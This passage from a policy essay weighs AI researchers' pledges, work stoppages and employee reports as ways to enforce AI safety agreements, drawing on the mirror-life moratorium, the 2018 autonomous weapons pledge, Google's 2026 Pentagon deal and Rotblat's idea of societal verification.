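Organisers could also let people take part in different ways. For example, a pledge could treat three months' unpaid leave by a researcher in San Francisco as equal to a private warning that an engineer in Hangzhou sends to a ministry or to the company's ethics committee. This may be fair in terms of personal risk, because the warning could endanger the engineer's career, while a wealthy American researcher might enjoy the time off.

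Private advice can also achieve more than a stoppage, as Velikhov's advice to Gorbachev did. But other signatories couldn't check that anyone had sent the warnings. The Chinese government could announce that 50 engineers had written to it, or deny that anyone had, and the labs would lose no working time either way. The letters would therefore be of no benefit to a researcher who had agreed to stop only if competitors stopped too.

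Private reports should therefore not count towards a condition meant to slow every lab at once. They could count towards a looser pledge, intended to show that people in several countries share a concern and have each done what they safely can. The trustees could publish separate totals for private reports and work stoppages so that readers don't confuse the two.

### The mirror-life moratorium

The proposal's author took the idea partly from biologists who gave up research on mirror life. Mirror organisms would be made of mirror images of the molecules found in known life. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They said nobody should create such bacteria without strong evidence that it would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for attempts to do so. Some of them had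 worked towards creating a mirror cell, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who stopped that work.

The scientists who decided not to make mirror bacteria needed no threshold or secret list. Their field was small, mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away, and few careers or fortunes depended on making them. Public funders could also enforce the decision by turning down applications. By contrast, AI researchers who stopped work would be giving up the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies.

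AI researchers could more easily copy the biologists by refusing one dangerous line of research. A commenter on the pledge proposal suggested ruling out models whose reasoning people can't read. Staff could promise not to train such models and continue their other work. The companies would lose less, so more people might sign, and outsiders could at least partly check whether the promise was kept by examining the models. Competitors would still be tempted to break it if models with unreadable reasoning worked much better.

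### The 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons

Thousands of AI researchers have already signed an international pledge about their own work. The Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, announced in July 2018 that more than 160 organisations and 2,400 people from 90 countries had signed a pledge on weapons that can kill without a human decision. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Demis Hassabis signed personally. The pledge now has 5,218 signatories.

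Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promised to "neither participate in nor support" making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge sets no minimum number of signatures and makes nobody responsible for checking compliance. It also doesn't define "support" or specify what signatories should do if their employer breaks the pledge.

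Google's negotiations with the Pentagon in 2026 tested the pledge, which Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had signed. The former DeepMind researcher has published an account of trying to persuade Dean to stop the deal. He or she collected about 250 signatures from colleagues on a letter to Dean, and met him in March with 25 pages of proposed contract terms and a plan for a review body. Dean also signed the court brief supporting Anthropic, and was the only Google executive to do so, according to this account.

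Google agreed to the deal in April. The contract says the AI is not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions. Dean stayed at Google. The researcher resigned and believes the pledge required Dean to do the same.

Dean could dispute that reading and reply that selling a general model to an army is not the same as supporting autonomous weapons. Google had also withdrawn in February from a Pentagon contest to build drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. The researcher infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave, but doesn't know what he told other executives in private. The pledge is worded so loosely that two signatories could honestly disagree about whether one of them had kept it. A pledge such as "I will resign if my employer signs a military contract without a binding ban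 on autonomous weapons" would have left much less room for argument.

The signatures may have had some effect on the customer instead. According to The New York Times, some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven after protests in 2018, and its researchers' signatures on the Anthropic brief added to their doubts. Employee pledges may therefore hurt a company's business before anyone acts on them, which gives the company a reason to discourage them.

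### Employees as monitors of agreements

Rotblat later proposed that scientists and other citizens help enforce disarmament treaties. He called this societal verification and described it in *A Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* (1993). Every country would pass a law making it a right and a duty to report violations to an international authority. Inspectors and satellites would do most of the checking, but a government planning to cheat would also risk being reported by its own engineers.

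Employee reporting may suit AI better than it suits nuclear weapons. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre or measure its electricity use, but can't tell from those numbers what the chips are computing. The engineers know whether the chips are serving customers or secretly training a forbidden model. Reporting a breach is also far easier than organising a stoppage, because one person can do it.

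However, people in different countries would not be equally free to report violations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 people in each of two countries know about a violation, and that each person has a 5% chance of reporting it in the first country and a 0.2% chance in the second. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one person reports it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, in the first country, and 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 10%, in the second. Silence would therefore be fairly good evidence of compliance in the first country but almost no evidence in the second.

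Democracies punish such reports too. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear plant, revealed Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Rotblat campaigned for his release.

An agreement between the United States and China could not rely on reports from lab employees unless both countries changed their laws. A Chinese engineer who sent test results to an international authority might be committing espionage. An American engineer would be less likely to be punished, but the federal exception for trade secrets doesn't cover disclosures to foreign inspectors.

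### The White House accord and the talks with China

Staff reports could already be useful under the voluntary AI accord that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

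An auditor paid by a company will mostly see what the company's managers choose to show. Employees could tell the auditor what is missing, but the law might not protect them. California's SB 53 doesn't protect reports made to a private auditor. Laws that protect people who report crimes wouldn't help either, because breaking a voluntary promise is usually not illegal.

The January standards could fill much of this gap without an act of Congress. Companies could agree to let auditors interview any employee without a manager present, and waive confidentiality agreements for those interviews. They could also promise not to punish employees for what they say to auditors. A written promise might give a dismissed employee grounds to sue, depending on its wording.

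The United States and China have committed to less. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After the presidents met in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement included this agreement. Because its terms are unpublished, an engineer can't report a breach of them.

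The incident channel is more promising, because each government could use reports from its own citizens. A Chinese engineer who told a ministry about an escaped model would be using an official route, and might qualify for the rewards Beijing has promised insiders. The ministry could then warn Washington without revealing its source. American staff could report to a federal agency in the same way, and neither group would have to contact a foreign organisation.

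This arrangement would work for accidents that both governments want to contain. It would not reveal a violation that a government had ordered, because the engineer would be reporting it to that same government. Rotblat wanted reports to go to an international authority for that reason. Until Chinese staff can report to one safely, the United States would need inspections or technical monitoring to check China's compliance, while China could learn a good deal about American labs from their employees and the press.
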